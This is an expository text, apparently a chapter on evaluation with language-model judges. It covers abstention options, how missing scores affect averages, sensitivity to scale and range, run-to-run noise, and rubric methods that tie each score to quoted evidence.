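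| Judge | Black image | No question | Neither image nor question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 8.8% | 52.0% | 87.3% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 16.1% | 51.0% | 95.6% |
| LLaVA-Critic 7B | 4.9% | 3.9% | 20.1% |

Two of the three judges, then, gave many of their scores when there was no question only because the format required a number. The judges did not overuse the "N/A" option. When the researchers made changes that shouldn't affect the score, such as altering the image slightly, the judges chose it in at most 0.5% of cases.

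Judges may have rarely used "N/A" with a black image partly because of the prompt, which allowed it when the instruction or the response was unclear, nonsensical or impossible to assess, but did not mention the image. A judge can also assess some answers partly without the picture. For example, one sample answer explains that an angle inscribed in a semicircle is a right angle, which is true whatever the figure looks like. When GPT-5 mini did give a number with neither the image nor the question, the score stayed high, dropping by only 0.15 on the same measure.

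### Judges that seldom abstain

A judge that is allowed to leave a score blank may not use the option well, even when nothing is missing from the packet. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026), ten physicians and nine language models labelled answers to medical questions as correct, incorrect or "abstain". Raters were meant to abstain when they lacked the expertise to judge an answer confidently. The median physician abstained on 2.68% of answers to the easiest questions and on 13.74% of answers to the hardest.

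Seven of the nine models abstained on at most 0.51% of the 19,000 answers. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini, the two that agreed most with the physicians, never abstained. The two models that abstained most, at 6.41% and 4.23%, agreed least with the physicians. One of them, Qwen3-4B, abstained less often on the hardest questions than on the easiest.

A low abstention rate isn't a fault if the judge's scores are accurate. Gemini 3 Flash agreed with the physicians' consensus almost as well as an individual physician did. Its Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.694, compared with 0.709 for the physician. But it disagreed with the consensus on about 12% of the answers that all ten physicians rated, and it marked none of them as uncertain.

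The wording of the option to abstain may discourage judges from using it. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) ran GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 1,225 yes-or-no judgements about chemistry answers and health advice. The judges could reply that they had insufficient evidence to decide, but the definition of that reply ended with "use rarely". None of them ever chose it. They had the answers and the criteria, though, so this result doesn't show how they would behave with evidence missing. By contrast, when Claude Opus 5 abstained on blank agent steps, the packets did lack the actions.

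### Why a guess pays

Developers have a reason to prefer models that guess, because of how they score them. In *Composition Collapse* (2026), a test of factual reasoning, a model may answer "insufficient evidence". That answer counts as correct only if the model could not have learned the fact in training, for example because the question is about a made-up entity. If the question is about a real fact from before the model's training cutoff, the answer counts as wrong.

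Suppose a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A model with a 30% chance of guessing a date correctly earns 0.3 points on average by guessing and nothing by abstaining. Guessing never scores worse than leaving a blank, however unlikely the guess is to be right. Developers who train or select models by such scores will end up with models that guess, and those models are then used as judges.

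A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a blank 0 and a wrong answer $-c$, then a guess with probability $p$ of being right is worth

$$p - c(1 - p)$$

on average. This is positive only if $p > c/(1+c)$. With a penalty of 1, guessing pays above a 50% chance of being right, and with a penalty of 3, above 75%. Whoever sets the rule can choose $c$ according to how much harm a wrong score would do.

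Leaving blanks out of the calculation creates the opposite problem, because a judge could get a perfect result by answering only the easiest items. Philipp and colleagues compute agreement only over the answers that a judge labelled, and Rao and Callison-Burch drop abstentions from their accuracy figures, which is reasonable when blanks are rare. The remedy is to report both the share of items scored and the error rate among them. *BatteryLake* (2026), a system that extracts facts about battery datasets from their documentation, uses both measures in its stated objective, which is to fill in as many fields as possible while keeping the error rate among the filled fields below a limit.

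It is uncertain how much of the forced-field effect comes from these incentives. Usman suggests that training teaches models to treat the format as a strict requirement and abstention as a mild preference, so they follow the format when the two conflict. This fits GPT-5.5, whose prose answers were almost all honest, but explains less about the small open-weight models, which also made things up in prose. *PhantomFill* compares finished models without varying their training, so the explanation remains untested.

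### What blanks can cost

An honest refusal can still break a pipeline that requires JSON. The software would have treated all 40 of Haiku's refusals as errors, and how it handles those errors affects the results. Opus 4.8 replied to the forced fields in prose in 39 of 53 trials. If the software discards those replies, 7 of the remaining 14 contain made-up values, so the share of inventions in the data rises from 13% to 50%. Retrying until the model returns valid JSON would also favour inventions.

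On the support tickets, Opus refused in a better way, by returning valid JSON of its own design with a status of "insufficient_data" and a reason. This still broke the requested format, but a program can read it. On the social-media posts, GPT-5.5 with the option to abstain was the only combination that made nothing up and kept to the format in every trial.

Judges may also leave the wrong items blank, or leave the right ones blank and do badly on the rest. Besides language models, Rao and Callison-Burch tested Jev, a classifier that returns a probability for each permitted answer. One criterion was whether a chatbot could recover from its own errors. Jev left 17 of 25 dialogues blank and answered "no" for the other 8. It disagreed with the human label on all 8, so its accuracy on the criterion, excluding the blanks, was zero. Most of the blanks were sensible, however. The human raters could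 mark the question as not applicable, often because the chatbot had made no error, and Jev left blank all seven dialogues that at least two of the five raters had marked this way.

Jev also left eight assistant replies blank for factual correctness, and human annotators had given six of them the top mark. A user who averaged the remaining scores would have left out mostly good replies. Some of the eight had little to check, such as "You're welcome! I'm glad I could help." The annotators couldn't abstain, so they may have given such replies the top mark because they had to enter a score. Another reply named breweries in a city, which a judge could have checked. Jev's option read "Cannot assess / not applicable", so a blank could mean either.

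Missing scores can cluster even when none of them are abstentions. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, 137 of Gemma 4 31B's 8,400 scores were missing (1.6%), but because each response needed seven scores, the gaps affected 10.4% of responses. Correctness and completeness accounted for 107 of the missing scores, and gaps were more common with long prompts.

Missing scores may also have been more common among bad responses. Thirty-five responses ran to the length limit, and nearly all of them ended in repeated, irrelevant or fabricated text. Gemma gave no completeness score to 5 of those 35 (14%), compared with 50 of all 1,200 responses (4%). Rerunning the judge with the same settings left the same scores missing. The evaluators compared judges only on the responses that all five had scored, and they note that the comparison describes only those responses.

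Menezes and colleagues found the most serious gap, in a safety evaluation. A Claude model scored answers from 1 to 10 on a Portuguese version of MT-Bench, a standard set of test questions. The judge refused to score two of the six safety questions, whichever model had answered them. The provider's interface returns refusals as normal responses with a special stop reason, so no error appeared and the software averaged the other four scores. When the researchers searched their records, they found the same refusals in all eight earlier reports that used the test.

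With two of six scores missing, the safety ranking is uncertain. Over the four scored answers, a competing model averaged 9.75 and Manacá averaged 9.00, a total difference of 3 points. The models' scores on each of the two unscored answers could differ by up to 9 points in either direction, which is enough to reverse the order. The researchers base their main safety claim on how often the models refused 218 harmful requests, which doesn't depend on this judge. They have since started reporting how many items were scored for each average and how many times the judge refused for each model.

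### A form that accepts a blank

The form a judge fills in should record why a score is missing. *EviBench* (2026), a test of questions about products, requires a status alongside the value. If the status is "insufficient", the value must be empty and a separate abstention field must be true. If it is "conflict", the value must also be empty and the model must name the two sources that disagree. Software can check these rules without having the right answer. But the model must still give its confidence as a number from 0 to 1 even when it abstains, and that number needs to be based on a measurement, like any other score.

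The builder of the warranty judge could let the score be a number or empty, and add a status with four values: scored, evidence missing, evidence conflicting, and not applicable. The software should reject any output that combines a number with one of the last three statuses. It should also record refusals, unreadable outputs and defective packets itself, since a judge can't report that its own output failed to parse. Zero is a bad substitute for an empty score because any program that averages the scores will treat it as a very low one.

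*BatteryLake* requires each value to come with a supporting quotation from a named source. Otherwise, the field reads "source page not stated". If the system enters a value where the sources state none, that counts as a hallucination, separately from a value it extracted wrongly. The same distinction separates a judge's invented scores from its mistaken ones.

Forms like these mainly help with models that leave scores blank when given the option. *PhantomFill*'s open-weight results show that a builder can't assume a model will do this, so the form needs to be tested on both items the judge should leave blank and items it should score.

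### Reporting an average with forty blanks

Suppose a judge rates 200 transcripts from 1 to 10 and leaves 40 of them unscored. The other 160 have a mean of 7.8, so their scores add up to 1,248. If every missing score would have been a 1, the mean for all 200 is

$$\frac{1248 + 40 \times 1}{200} = 6.44$$

and if every one would have been a 10, it is

$$\frac{1248 + 40 \times 10}{200} = 8.24$$

The full mean must lie between these two values, whatever the reason for the blanks. In general, if the judge scored a share $s$ of the items with mean $m$, on a scale from $L$ to $U$, the bounds are $sm + (1-s)L$ and $sm + (1-s)U$. The distance between them is $(1-s)(U-L)$, which here is 0.2 × 9 = 1.8 points. The distance would be at most half a point only if the judge left no more than 11 of the 200 transcripts blank.

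This range, which is not a confidence interval, covers only the uncertainty from the missing scores. It is calculated as if the 160 scores were correct. Errors by the judge and chance in which transcripts were sampled add further uncertainty.

The bounds are wide, but they can still inform a decision. If the system needs a mean of 7 to pass, the 40 unscored transcripts would have to average at least (1,400 − 1,248)/40 = 3.8. Someone who knows why those scores are blank may be able to say whether that is likely. If a rival system has a mean of 7.5 with no blanks, the first system looks better by 0.3 points, but it is better only if its unscored transcripts average more than 6.3.

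A person can narrow the range by scoring a random sample of the blanks with the full evidence. If ten of the 40 are scored and average 5, the estimated mean for all 200 transcripts is (1,248 + 40 × 5)/200 = 7.24, with a margin of error for the small sample. Filling the blanks with a default is worse. Zeros would give a mean of 6.24, which is lower than if every blank had received the scale's minimum score. The midpoint of 5.5 would give a plausible mean of 7.34, but with no evidence about the 40 transcripts behind it.

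Blanks that mean "not applicable" need different treatment because those transcripts have no true score. If 8 of the 40 blanks were of this kind, the calculation would exclude them, and the mean for the other 192 transcripts would lie between 6.67 and 8.17. If all 40 had a true score, the report could read: "Mean 7.8 for 160 of 200 transcripts. Unscored: 40 (25 evidence missing, 10 judge refusals, 5 unreadable outputs). Possible mean for all 200: 6.44 to 8.24."

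## Choosing a scale and the number of digits

A judge that has the evidence it needs and may leave a score blank still needs a scale, and its scores partly reflect a tendency to give some numbers more often than others. In *CBEVAL*, Shaikh, Dandekar and colleagues (2024) had a language model grade 1,000 student essays from 1 to 100, and the grades clustered on multiples of 5. Across all the datasets and criteria they tried, the models gave 65 most often.

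These were 2024 models, mainly GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Human teachers also like round marks, but essays differ in quality by small degrees, so a grader that used the whole scale would give 64 and 66 about as often as 65.

### Correcting for favourite numbers

If a model tends to output certain numbers regardless of the text it scores, it should show the same tendency when it has no text to score. *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* describes a correction based on this idea.

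1. The researchers collect ten differently worded requests for a random whole number within the judge's range.
2. For each request, they read off the probability that the model assigns to each number on the scale, and average over the ten. Call the result $R(y)$.
3. A model without preferences would give each of the $K$ numbers a probability of $1/K$. The correction for a number is $B(y) = \log(1/K) - \log R(y)$, which is negative for favourites and positive for neglected numbers.
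4. When the model scores a real answer, they add $\lambda B(y)$ to its raw value for each number before converting these values to probabilities. The final score is the mean.

The last step amounts to multiplying each score's probability by $\left(\frac{1/K}{R(y)}\right)^{\lambda}$ and rescaling so that the total is 1. The judge from the first section gave probabilities of 0.15 to "3", 0.45 to "4" and 0.40 to "5", with a mean of 4.25. Suppose that when asked for a random number from 1 to 5, it gives 5 with probability 0.4, and 3 and 4 with probability 0.2 each. With $\lambda = 1$, the correction halves the weight of "5" and leaves the other two unchanged. After rescaling, the probabilities are 0.19, 0.56 and 0.25, and the mean falls to 4.06.

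The researchers tested five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The table gives the average rank correlation with human scores, where 1 means identical rankings.

| Task | Uncorrected | Corrected | Corrected, with the task's instructions in the random-number request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence of summaries | 0.344 | 0.350 | 0.380 |
| Similarity of two sentences | 0.619 | 0.650 | 0.715 |
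| Relatedness of two sentences | 0.563 | 0.581 | 0.617 |
| Helpfulness of answers | 0.130 | 0.144 | 0.138 |

Most of the gain on sentence similarity came from one model, Llama 3.1 8B, which went from 0.07 to 0.47. The average of the other four rose only from 0.755 to 0.776. An older method, which measures the judge's preference by giving it an empty input such as "N/A", did slightly better on relatedness (0.628) and helpfulness (0.156).

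The failure on helpfulness shows a weakness in the idea, which is that the numbers a model gives most often when scoring can differ from those it gives most often when asked for random numbers. On that scale of 0 to 4, four of the five models gave most answers a 3, although the most common human score was 4. But the models had little preference for 3 when asked for random numbers, so the correction made 3 even more likely.

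The method also requires access to token probabilities and some items with trusted scores for choosing $\lambda$. It adds no evidence, so applying it to the warranty judge would only replace 87 with another invented score.

### Changing only the range

Kim and colleagues had GPT-5 mini grade the same 2,284 answers on thirteen numerical ranges. The prompt asked for a single number reflecting correctness, completeness and quality, and only the two ends of the range changed. To compare the results, they converted each score to a common scale:

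$$\text{converted score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{score} - \text{minimum}}{\text{maximum} - \text{minimum}}$$

The table shows the average converted scores for some of the ranges on three of the six benchmarks. The last column gives the share of instruction-following scores that differed by more than 10 points from the score on the 0–5 range.

| Range | Maths problems | Open-ended requests | Following instructions | Moved by more than 10 points |
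|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 86.5 | 97.4 | 83.2 | – |
| 0 to 1 | 85.7 | 94.9 | 80.2 | 28.1% |
| 0 to 10 | 86.8 | 93.3 | 81.4 | 20.0% |
| 0 to 100 | 87.8 | 93.3 | 82.5 | 24.2% |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 85.2 | 88.3 | 77.2 | 32.2% |
| −2.35 to 7.85 | 88.3 | 94.5 | 83.3 | 28.8% |

An average can hide the effect of changing the range. The instruction-following average was almost the same on the range from −2.35 to 7.85 as on 0 to 5, but more than a quarter of the individual scores moved by over 10 points. Over all six benchmarks and twelve alternative ranges, 14.2% of scores moved by over 10 points and 5.7% by more than 20. Some of this movement would occur between two runs on the same range, and the study doesn't subtract it.

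The worst ranges were those whose maximum was just above a more familiar number. On a scale from 6.0 to 7.0, the judge gave 7.0 to 78% of the answers. On a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, it gave 7.0 to 58.5% of them, apparently still treating 7 as full marks even though it was now worth only 80 on the common scale.

Explaining the maximum helped more on maths problems than on open-ended requests. Kim and colleagues told the judge to give 7.2 to a fully correct answer and 6.2 to a completely wrong one. The share of scores more than 10 points away from the 0–5 result fell from 64.8% to 3.2% on maths problems, but only from 97.1% to 71.6% on open-ended requests, where "fully correct" has no clear meaning.

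The range matters more for pass marks than for rankings. When GPT-5 mini graded eight models on six of the ranges, their order never changed on either benchmark. But on open-ended requests, GPT-4o mini averaged 71.3 on the 0–5 range and 67.2 on the 0–10 range, so with a pass mark of 70 it would pass on the first and fail on the second.

Kim and colleagues also measured discrimination, the chance that a correct answer gets a higher score than a wrong one, with ties counting half. It ran from 0.696 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.934 for GPT-5.4. They report one figure per judge rather than one per range, so we can't tell from the study whether changing the range makes a judge worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. A judge with good discrimination can still give unstable scores. Gemma 3 4B reached 0.875, but 88% of its scores moved by more than 10 points between the 0–5 and 0.74–1.48 ranges.

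Even when a scale is fixed at five levels, the way the prompt presents them affects the scores. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, replaced the digits 1 to 5 with letters or Roman numerals, or listed the rubric's levels in a different order. Depending on the edit and the dataset, 16% to 28% of GPT-4o's scores changed, usually by one point.

### Which range agrees best with people

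Human and model scores agreed most closely on a 0–5 scale in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). Twelve graduate students and six language models scored 150 items on three scales, all of which allowed fractions. The study compared the average human score with the average model score using an intraclass correlation, which, unlike an ordinary correlation, falls if the models score everything one point too high. Agreement was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.805 on 0–10 and 0.840 on 0–100.

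The 0–5 scale's lead over 0–100 is too small to rely on, and the best scale depended on the task. It was 0–100 for sentence similarity (0.928 against 0.905) and 0–10 for open-ended chat answers (0.570 against 0.517), but each of these results comes from only 25 items. The researchers also reran two models at four temperatures (temperature controls how randomly the model picks among likely tokens). The 0–5 scale came first in five of the eight comparisons and tied in one.

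The type of task affected agreement far more than the scale did. On the 0–5 scale, agreement between people and models was 0.905 for sentence similarity but 0.582 for the quality of summaries. The models also agreed with each other much less about summaries (0.573) than the students did (0.930).

### Repeat runs, ties and crowding near the top

A judge can give the same answer different scores on the same scale. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) tested twelve judges on the preferred and rejected answers to 5,000 prompts. Each judge scored every answer ten times at a temperature of 0.7. The share of scores that matched the judge's most common score for that answer was 70% to 80% for the steadiest judges and 40% to 50% for the least steady.

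Setting the temperature to 0, so that the software picks the most likely token each time, doesn't reliably stop scores from varying between runs. Lau (2026), in *Same Input, Different Scores*, ran five commercial models ten times each on answers from a company chatbot. At 0, Gemini 2.5 Flash became almost perfectly consistent and the GPT models became more consistent, but the two Claude models hardly improved. Scores for completeness varied most.

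Some of the disagreement between judges came from different standards of completeness rather than noise, so more runs would not settle it. For example, one answer explained why the chatbot couldn't supply a diagram. Gemini gave the answer full marks for completeness, while a GPT model gave it 0.5 because the answer suggested no alternative.

Judges also crowd their scores near the top of the scale. In Girrbach and colleagues' experiment, strong judges gave even the rejected answers an average score between 7 and 8 out of 10. This produces ties, which a longer scale should break. The table shows how often two of the judges ranked pairs of answers in the same order as GPT-4.

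| Judge and scale | Preferred answer higher | Tie | Rejected answer higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, 1 to 5 | 50.1% | 42.5% | 7.4% |
| Llama 70B, 1 to 10 | 61.2% | 27.1% | 11.7% |
| Qwen2.5 70B, 1 to 5 | 35.7% | 51.8% | 12.5% |
| Qwen2.5 70B, 1 to 10 | 38.9% | 44.2% | 16.9% |

For Llama, the longer scale turned 15.4% of the pairs from ties into decisions, and about seven in ten of those decisions were correct. For Qwen, correct decisions rose by 3.2 percentage points and wrong ones by 4.4, so the extra levels broke ties no better than a coin toss would.

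A rubric does not always prevent crowding. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (Son, Yang and colleagues, 2026), judges scored solutions to research-level maths problems from 1 to 10, with a written description of the levels. The two GPT-OSS judges used most of the scale, but the two Qwen judges put most of their scores near 10, although more than half of the model-written solutions were wrong.

### Averaging over the score probabilities

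A builder who can see the token probabilities can use the mean score they imply instead of the printed score, as the first section described. If the judge writes its score straight away, this mean is the average that a very large number of random draws would approach, so a single run removes the noise of the draw. If the judge reasons first, the probabilities depend on that reasoning, so another run may give a different mean.

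Girrbach and colleagues compared this mean with a printed score from 1 to 10 on ten sets of answer pairs, breaking ties at random. The share of pairs in the right order rose from 0.74 to 0.80 for Phi-4 and from 0.76 to 0.80 for Llama 3.3 70B. Much of the gain probably came from ties, because a mean of 7.9 ranks above a mean of 7.6, while the printed score would have been 8 for both. The mean had no such advantage when they compared the scores with marks that people or GPT-4 had given to single answers. The correlation for Phi-4 was 0.59 with either score.

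The method failed with two of the judges. For Qwen3 14B, accuracy on pairs fell from 0.74 to 0.64, and the correlation with marks fell from 0.53 to 0.29. Prometheus, which its developers trained as a judge, did not answer with a bare number, so it produced no usable mean. On a scale to 100, the software must also add up the probabilities of complete numbers rather than first digits, or it will repeat the error that turned an 85 into an 8.

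Girrbach and colleagues note that such scores can be stretched to fill the scale, and they consider the crowding solved. Stretching spreads the scores out but doesn't change their order or calibrate them.

A mean can also hide disagreement between runs. At a temperature of 1, Lau's Gemini judge rated the accuracy of a few answers 0 in some runs and 1 in others. If the runs split evenly, the mean is 0.5, which looks like a rating of "half accurate" even though no run gave that rating. The whole distribution is worth storing so that someone can check whether the judge alternated between two readings.

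### How many digits a score can carry

Suppose a builder scores one answer 20 times on a scale from 0 to 100, and the scores have a standard deviation of 4 points. If a second answer is equally noisy, the difference between one score for each has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{4^2 + 4^2} = 5.7$ points. Two answers of equal quality will then differ by up to

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{2} \times 4 = 11.1$$

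points in 95% of comparisons, assuming that the noise is roughly normal and independent between runs. Two single scores must therefore be about 11 points apart before the builder can tell them apart. An 87 and an 80 might easily swap places on the next run.

Steps of 11 points divide the scale into about nine distinguishable levels, so a single run gives about as much information as a mark out of ten. If nearly all the judge's scores fall between 70 and 95, that range covers only about two steps.

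Averaging $n$ runs of each answer divides the 11.1 points by $\sqrt{n}$. Five runs per answer reduce it to 5 points, and sixteen to 2.8. In the maths study, Son and colleagues found that the average of eight runs was typically within half a point of the average of 64, on a ten-point scale.

The mean of many scores can support more digits than any single score. If the judge scores 200 answers once each, run-to-run noise adds only $4/\sqrt{200} \approx 0.3$ points to the uncertainty of the mean score. Builders should therefore calculate averages from the raw scores and round only when they show an individual score to a reader.

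The calculation covers only run-to-run noise. Reruns won't reveal a bias toward a particular number, or a shift caused by the range or the order of the rubric, because these effects are the same in every run. They also won't reveal an invented score. If the warranty judge's 87 never varied, its calculated precision would be unlimited.

### Yes or no, a short scale or a long one

For a question with one correct answer, such as whether a date is right, yes or no is enough, and a second reader can check the verdict. A builder can also split a broad quality into a checklist of such questions. But the probability of "yes" is a poor measure of degree. In tests by Girrbach and colleagues, it was usually close to 0 or 1. For Phi-4, its correlation with marks for single answers was 0.52, compared with 0.59 for the mean on a numerical scale.

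The choice of scale may hardly matter if the aim is only to rank answers and the budget allows many runs. Son and colleagues scored the maths solutions with a 1–10 prompt, a 0–7 prompt and a yes/no prompt, averaging 64 runs of each. For both GPT-OSS judges, the rank correlations between the three sets of results were all above 0.9.

A short scale of whole numbers suits qualities that come in degrees, such as clarity, provided the rubric describes each level. The builder should check the scores from a trial batch before settling on a scale. If nearly all of them are 5s, the descriptions probably need rewriting so that fewer answers qualify for the top level. Adding more levels may only break ties at random, as it did for Qwen2.5.

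A scale to 100 is worth using when the builder has measured the noise and plans to average over runs or over many answers. Its endpoints should be familiar, and the prompt should explain what the maximum means. A safer way to compare scores from two different ranges is to score the same sample of answers on both and see how far the results differ. Converting the scores to percentages is not enough to justify putting them in the same table.

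The judge doesn't need a scale to 100 to assess the end date or the clarity of the explanation in the reply about the dishwasher. It could answer "yes", "no" or "cannot tell" when asked whether the date is right, and rate the clarity from 1 to 5.

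## Tying each score to evidence that can be checked

If the judge only answers "no" when asked whether the dishwasher's warranty end date is right, a reader who doubts the answer has to check the warranty terms from scratch. Checking is easier if the judge answers small questions and quotes the text behind each answer. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes RULERS, a grading system built on this idea and tested on essays, summaries and other short texts.

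### How RULERS marks an essay

A language model first turns the official rubric into a checklist. For ASAP 2.0, a collection of school essays that human raters marked from 1 to 6, the checklist had 20 items grouped under position, use of evidence, organisation and language. One item was whether the essay gives its reasons in a coherent order. Each item specifies the kind of evidence the judge must supply, such as a quoted sentence or a paragraph. The system saves the checklist, records its hash and uses it unchanged for every essay, so the judge can't interpret the rubric differently for different students.

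A locked checklist stays the same, but it may still be a poor version of the rubric, so someone should read it before locking it. Hong and colleagues generated the checklist three times for each of their four datasets. Nearly every item had a basis in the rubric, but the kinds of evidence the items called for varied much more. For the summaries, the number of items that called for a single quoted sentence averaged 11.7 out of 20, with a standard deviation of 7.2.

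A program then splits the essay into numbered sentences and paragraphs. The judge scores each item 0 (absent), 1 (partly present) or 2 (clearly present) and cites the text that supports the score. In the published example, a student urges readers to join the Seagoing Cowboys, who helped people overseas after the Second World War. The judge gave a 2 for relevant use of the source and quoted "It made me more aware of people of other countries and their needs". It gave a 1 for grammar and spelling and quoted "oppurtunity of a lifetime".

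Next, a program checks that each quotation appears word for word in the sentence or paragraph that the judge cited. All eight in the example passed. Short quotations aren't enough to score some criteria, such as overall readability, so the judge can lower its stated confidence on those or flag them for human review.

The judge doesn't choose the score for each quality. A program calculates it from the item decisions. If a quality has $n$ items with decisions $d_1, \dots, d_n$, its share of the available points is

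$$\mu = \frac{\sum_j d_j}{2n}$$

Suppose the five items for one quality get 2, 1, 2, 0 and 1. They total 6 points out of 10, so $\mu = 0.6$. On a scale from 1 to 6, the score is $1 + 0.6 \times 5 = 4$. A reader who thinks the 0 should have been a 2 can work out that the score would be 5.

The last step is harder to retrace. The researchers fitted a statistical model to 200 texts with human marks, and it combines the quality scores with the essay's length, the judge's confidence and a few other signals. The Cowboys essay's quality scores were 4, 4, 3 and 3, an average of 3.5, and the model gave it a final mark of 4, the same as the human mark. Because length is one of the inputs, two essays with identical item decisions can get different final marks.

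### How much the quotations add

Hong and colleagues measured agreement with human marks by quadratic weighted kappa, which counts a mark two points off four times as heavily as a mark one point off. With GPT-4o on ASAP 2.0, RULERS reached 0.71, while asking the model only for an overall mark reached 0.44.

RULERS agreed most closely with people in 14 of the 16 combinations of judge and dataset. In the other two, where the Llama judges scored summaries, it lost to CheckEval, an earlier checklist method that requires no quotations. RULERS scored 0.206 against CheckEval's 0.259 with the 8B model, and 0.445 against 0.461 with the 70B model, a gap well within the margin of error. All four judges were models from 2024, so the gains may differ in size with current ones.

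In these comparisons, only RULERS was fitted to human marks. The researchers therefore fitted the other methods in the same way, using GPT-4o mini, and also ran RULERS without the quotations.

| Dataset | Overall mark | Overall mark, fitted | RULERS without quotations | RULERS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School essays (ASAP 2.0) | 0.458 | 0.541 | 0.683 | 0.708 |
| Summaries | 0.328 | 0.366 | 0.374 | 0.398 |
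| Essays by learners of English | 0.240 | 0.345 | 0.509 | 0.529 |
| Sentences written from data | 0.492 | 0.561 | 0.561 | 0.614 |

Fitting alone closed between a third and just over half of the gap between the overall mark and RULERS. The quotations added 0.020 to 0.052, less than the locked checklist or the final matching to the spread of human marks added on any dataset. None of the four gains from quotations is large compared with the sampling error, which was 0.022 to 0.041 for the version without quotations, but all four are positive, so a small real effect is plausible.

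The fitted comparison also gives RULERS an advantage, because its fit could use length and confidence while the other methods' fits could use only the final score. Longer essays tend to get higher marks, so length may account for some of the lead on essays. The study doesn't include a fit on length alone, which would have shown how much. RULERS also needs more labelled examples. With only 50 marked summaries for the fit, it reached 0.281, compared with 0.362 for the fitted overall mark.

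The main argument for quotations is therefore that they let a reader check a score, although using them takes about 4,800 tokens per school essay instead of 1,400. That argument is reasonable, but Hong and colleagues did not test whether readers catch more of the judge's mistakes when they have the quotations.

### Notes first, verdict last

A judge that has already reached a verdict can pick quotations to support it. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tried to prevent this with a procedure called Proof-Before-Preference, in which a judge compares two summaries of the same document. The judge first writes notes on the accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency of each summary, citing passages for every note, and may not yet state a preference. The system then locks the notes, and the judge uses only them to score each summary from 0 to 5 on every criterion.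 The totals decide which summary is better or whether they tie, and the judge writes a one-sentence justification that must refer to the notes.

The researchers tested whether irrelevant labels could sway the verdict. They kept the texts the same and varied what the judge saw beside them:

- Blind: the summaries have no labels.
- True: the labels say which summary came from a language model and which from an older program that extracts sentences.
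- Flipped: the two labels change places.
- Placebo: the summaries carry credible-looking badges that say nothing about quality.
- Revealed later: the judge decides with flipped labels, then sees the true ones and may change its verdict.

In most of the tests, one language model had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other, so even the "true" labels were partly made up. A tie was usually the right answer. Of 100 sampled pairs, one human reader judged 94 to be ties and another judged 92.

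The table shows the verdicts of one judge, Llama 3.1 8B, on 1,000 comparisons. Each cell gives the number of times the judge preferred the first summary, preferred the second, and called a tie. In the first procedure, the judge gives a verdict and then explains it. The second procedure also lists the four criteria in the prompt.

| Labels | Verdict, then explanation | With criteria listed | With locked notes |
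|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | 470 / 530 / 0 | 110 / 86 / 804 | 37 / 39 / 924 |
| True | 860 / 140 / 0 | 660 / 142 / 198 | 42 / 38 / 920 |
| Flipped | 760 / 240 / 0 | 645 / 155 / 200 | 41 / 42 / 917 |
| Placebo | 680 / 320 / 0 | 620 / 167 / 213 | 44 / 39 / 917 |

Listing the criteria produced many ties, but most disappeared once labels were shown. With locked notes, the labels had almost no effect on any of the five judges. When the labels were revealed later, the judges changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts under the first two procedures but only 5% to 22% with locked notes.

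The flipped row is hard to interpret because the judge kept choosing the first summary even though its label had changed. Tapwal and colleagues call the first procedure's results in this condition strong anchoring in one passage and negligible anchoring in another.

A bigger weakness is that the judges with locked notes called a tie in 82% to 94% of the comparisons. That is close to the human readers' rate, but labels would also have no effect on a judge that always answered "tie", and such a judge would be useless for choosing a summary. When summaries by a language model competed with those of the older programs, the judges preferred the language model's at least 97% of the time, but the paper doesn't specify which procedure the judges used. The judges were small, old models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the paper reports no confidence intervals. Unlike RULERS, the published procedure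 has no program to check that the cited passages exist.

### When a genuine quotation isn't the reason

Judges readily write unfaithful rationales, which give plausible reasons that did not produce the verdict. Tapwal and colleagues padded one summary with redundant text. When judges gave their verdict before their explanation, 30% to 55% of the explanations reflected the padding, for instance by treating length as a sign of detail. Listing the criteria raised the share to 48% to 70%, perhaps because it gave the judges more headings under which to praise the longer text. With locked notes, the share was 15% to 26%.

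Text that a language model writes after a score, such as a rationale or a quotation, cannot have influenced that score. In the published RULERS example, each item's decision comes before its quotation. Swapping the two fields is easy and would allow the quotation to affect the decision, but the judge may still lean towards a verdict from the start and choose quotations that fit it.

The program's check only establishes that the quoted words appear in the essay, so it doesn't settle this either. For the item about giving reasons in a coherent order, the judge gave the Cowboys essay a 1 and cited the student's statement that "people should join the Seagoing Cowboys program for a few different reasons". The quotation passed the check, but a sentence announcing some reasons can't show what order they come in.

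When someone checks an item and finds that the quoted passage supports the decision, the decision has a measurement basis, however the model arrived at it. But a team that checks 50 essays out of 5,000 relies on the judge having used the evidence in the other 4,950. A stored quotation lets the team check a score, but the team can only find out whether the score depends on the evidence by changing the evidence and scoring again.

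### Omissions leave nothing to quote

A quotation can support the claim that something is in a text, but not that something is missing, and LLM judges are bad at noticing what is missing. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem in the notes that AI systems write from recordings of medical consultations. In published human audits of such notes, omissions made up 54% to 86% of all errors.

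The researchers made pairs of notes, one complete and one with a single planted error. In 293 pairs, the flawed note was missing the main statement of a fact from the consultation. In another 202, it had an added or altered statement. A judge read the transcript with each note separately and scored the note. The researchers then calculated how often the flawed note scored lower, counting ties as half, so chance is 0.5.

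Eight versions of the judge scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered statements but only 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions. Even the best version was of no use on individual notes, because it flagged 8.3% of notes with an omission and 6.5% of complete ones.

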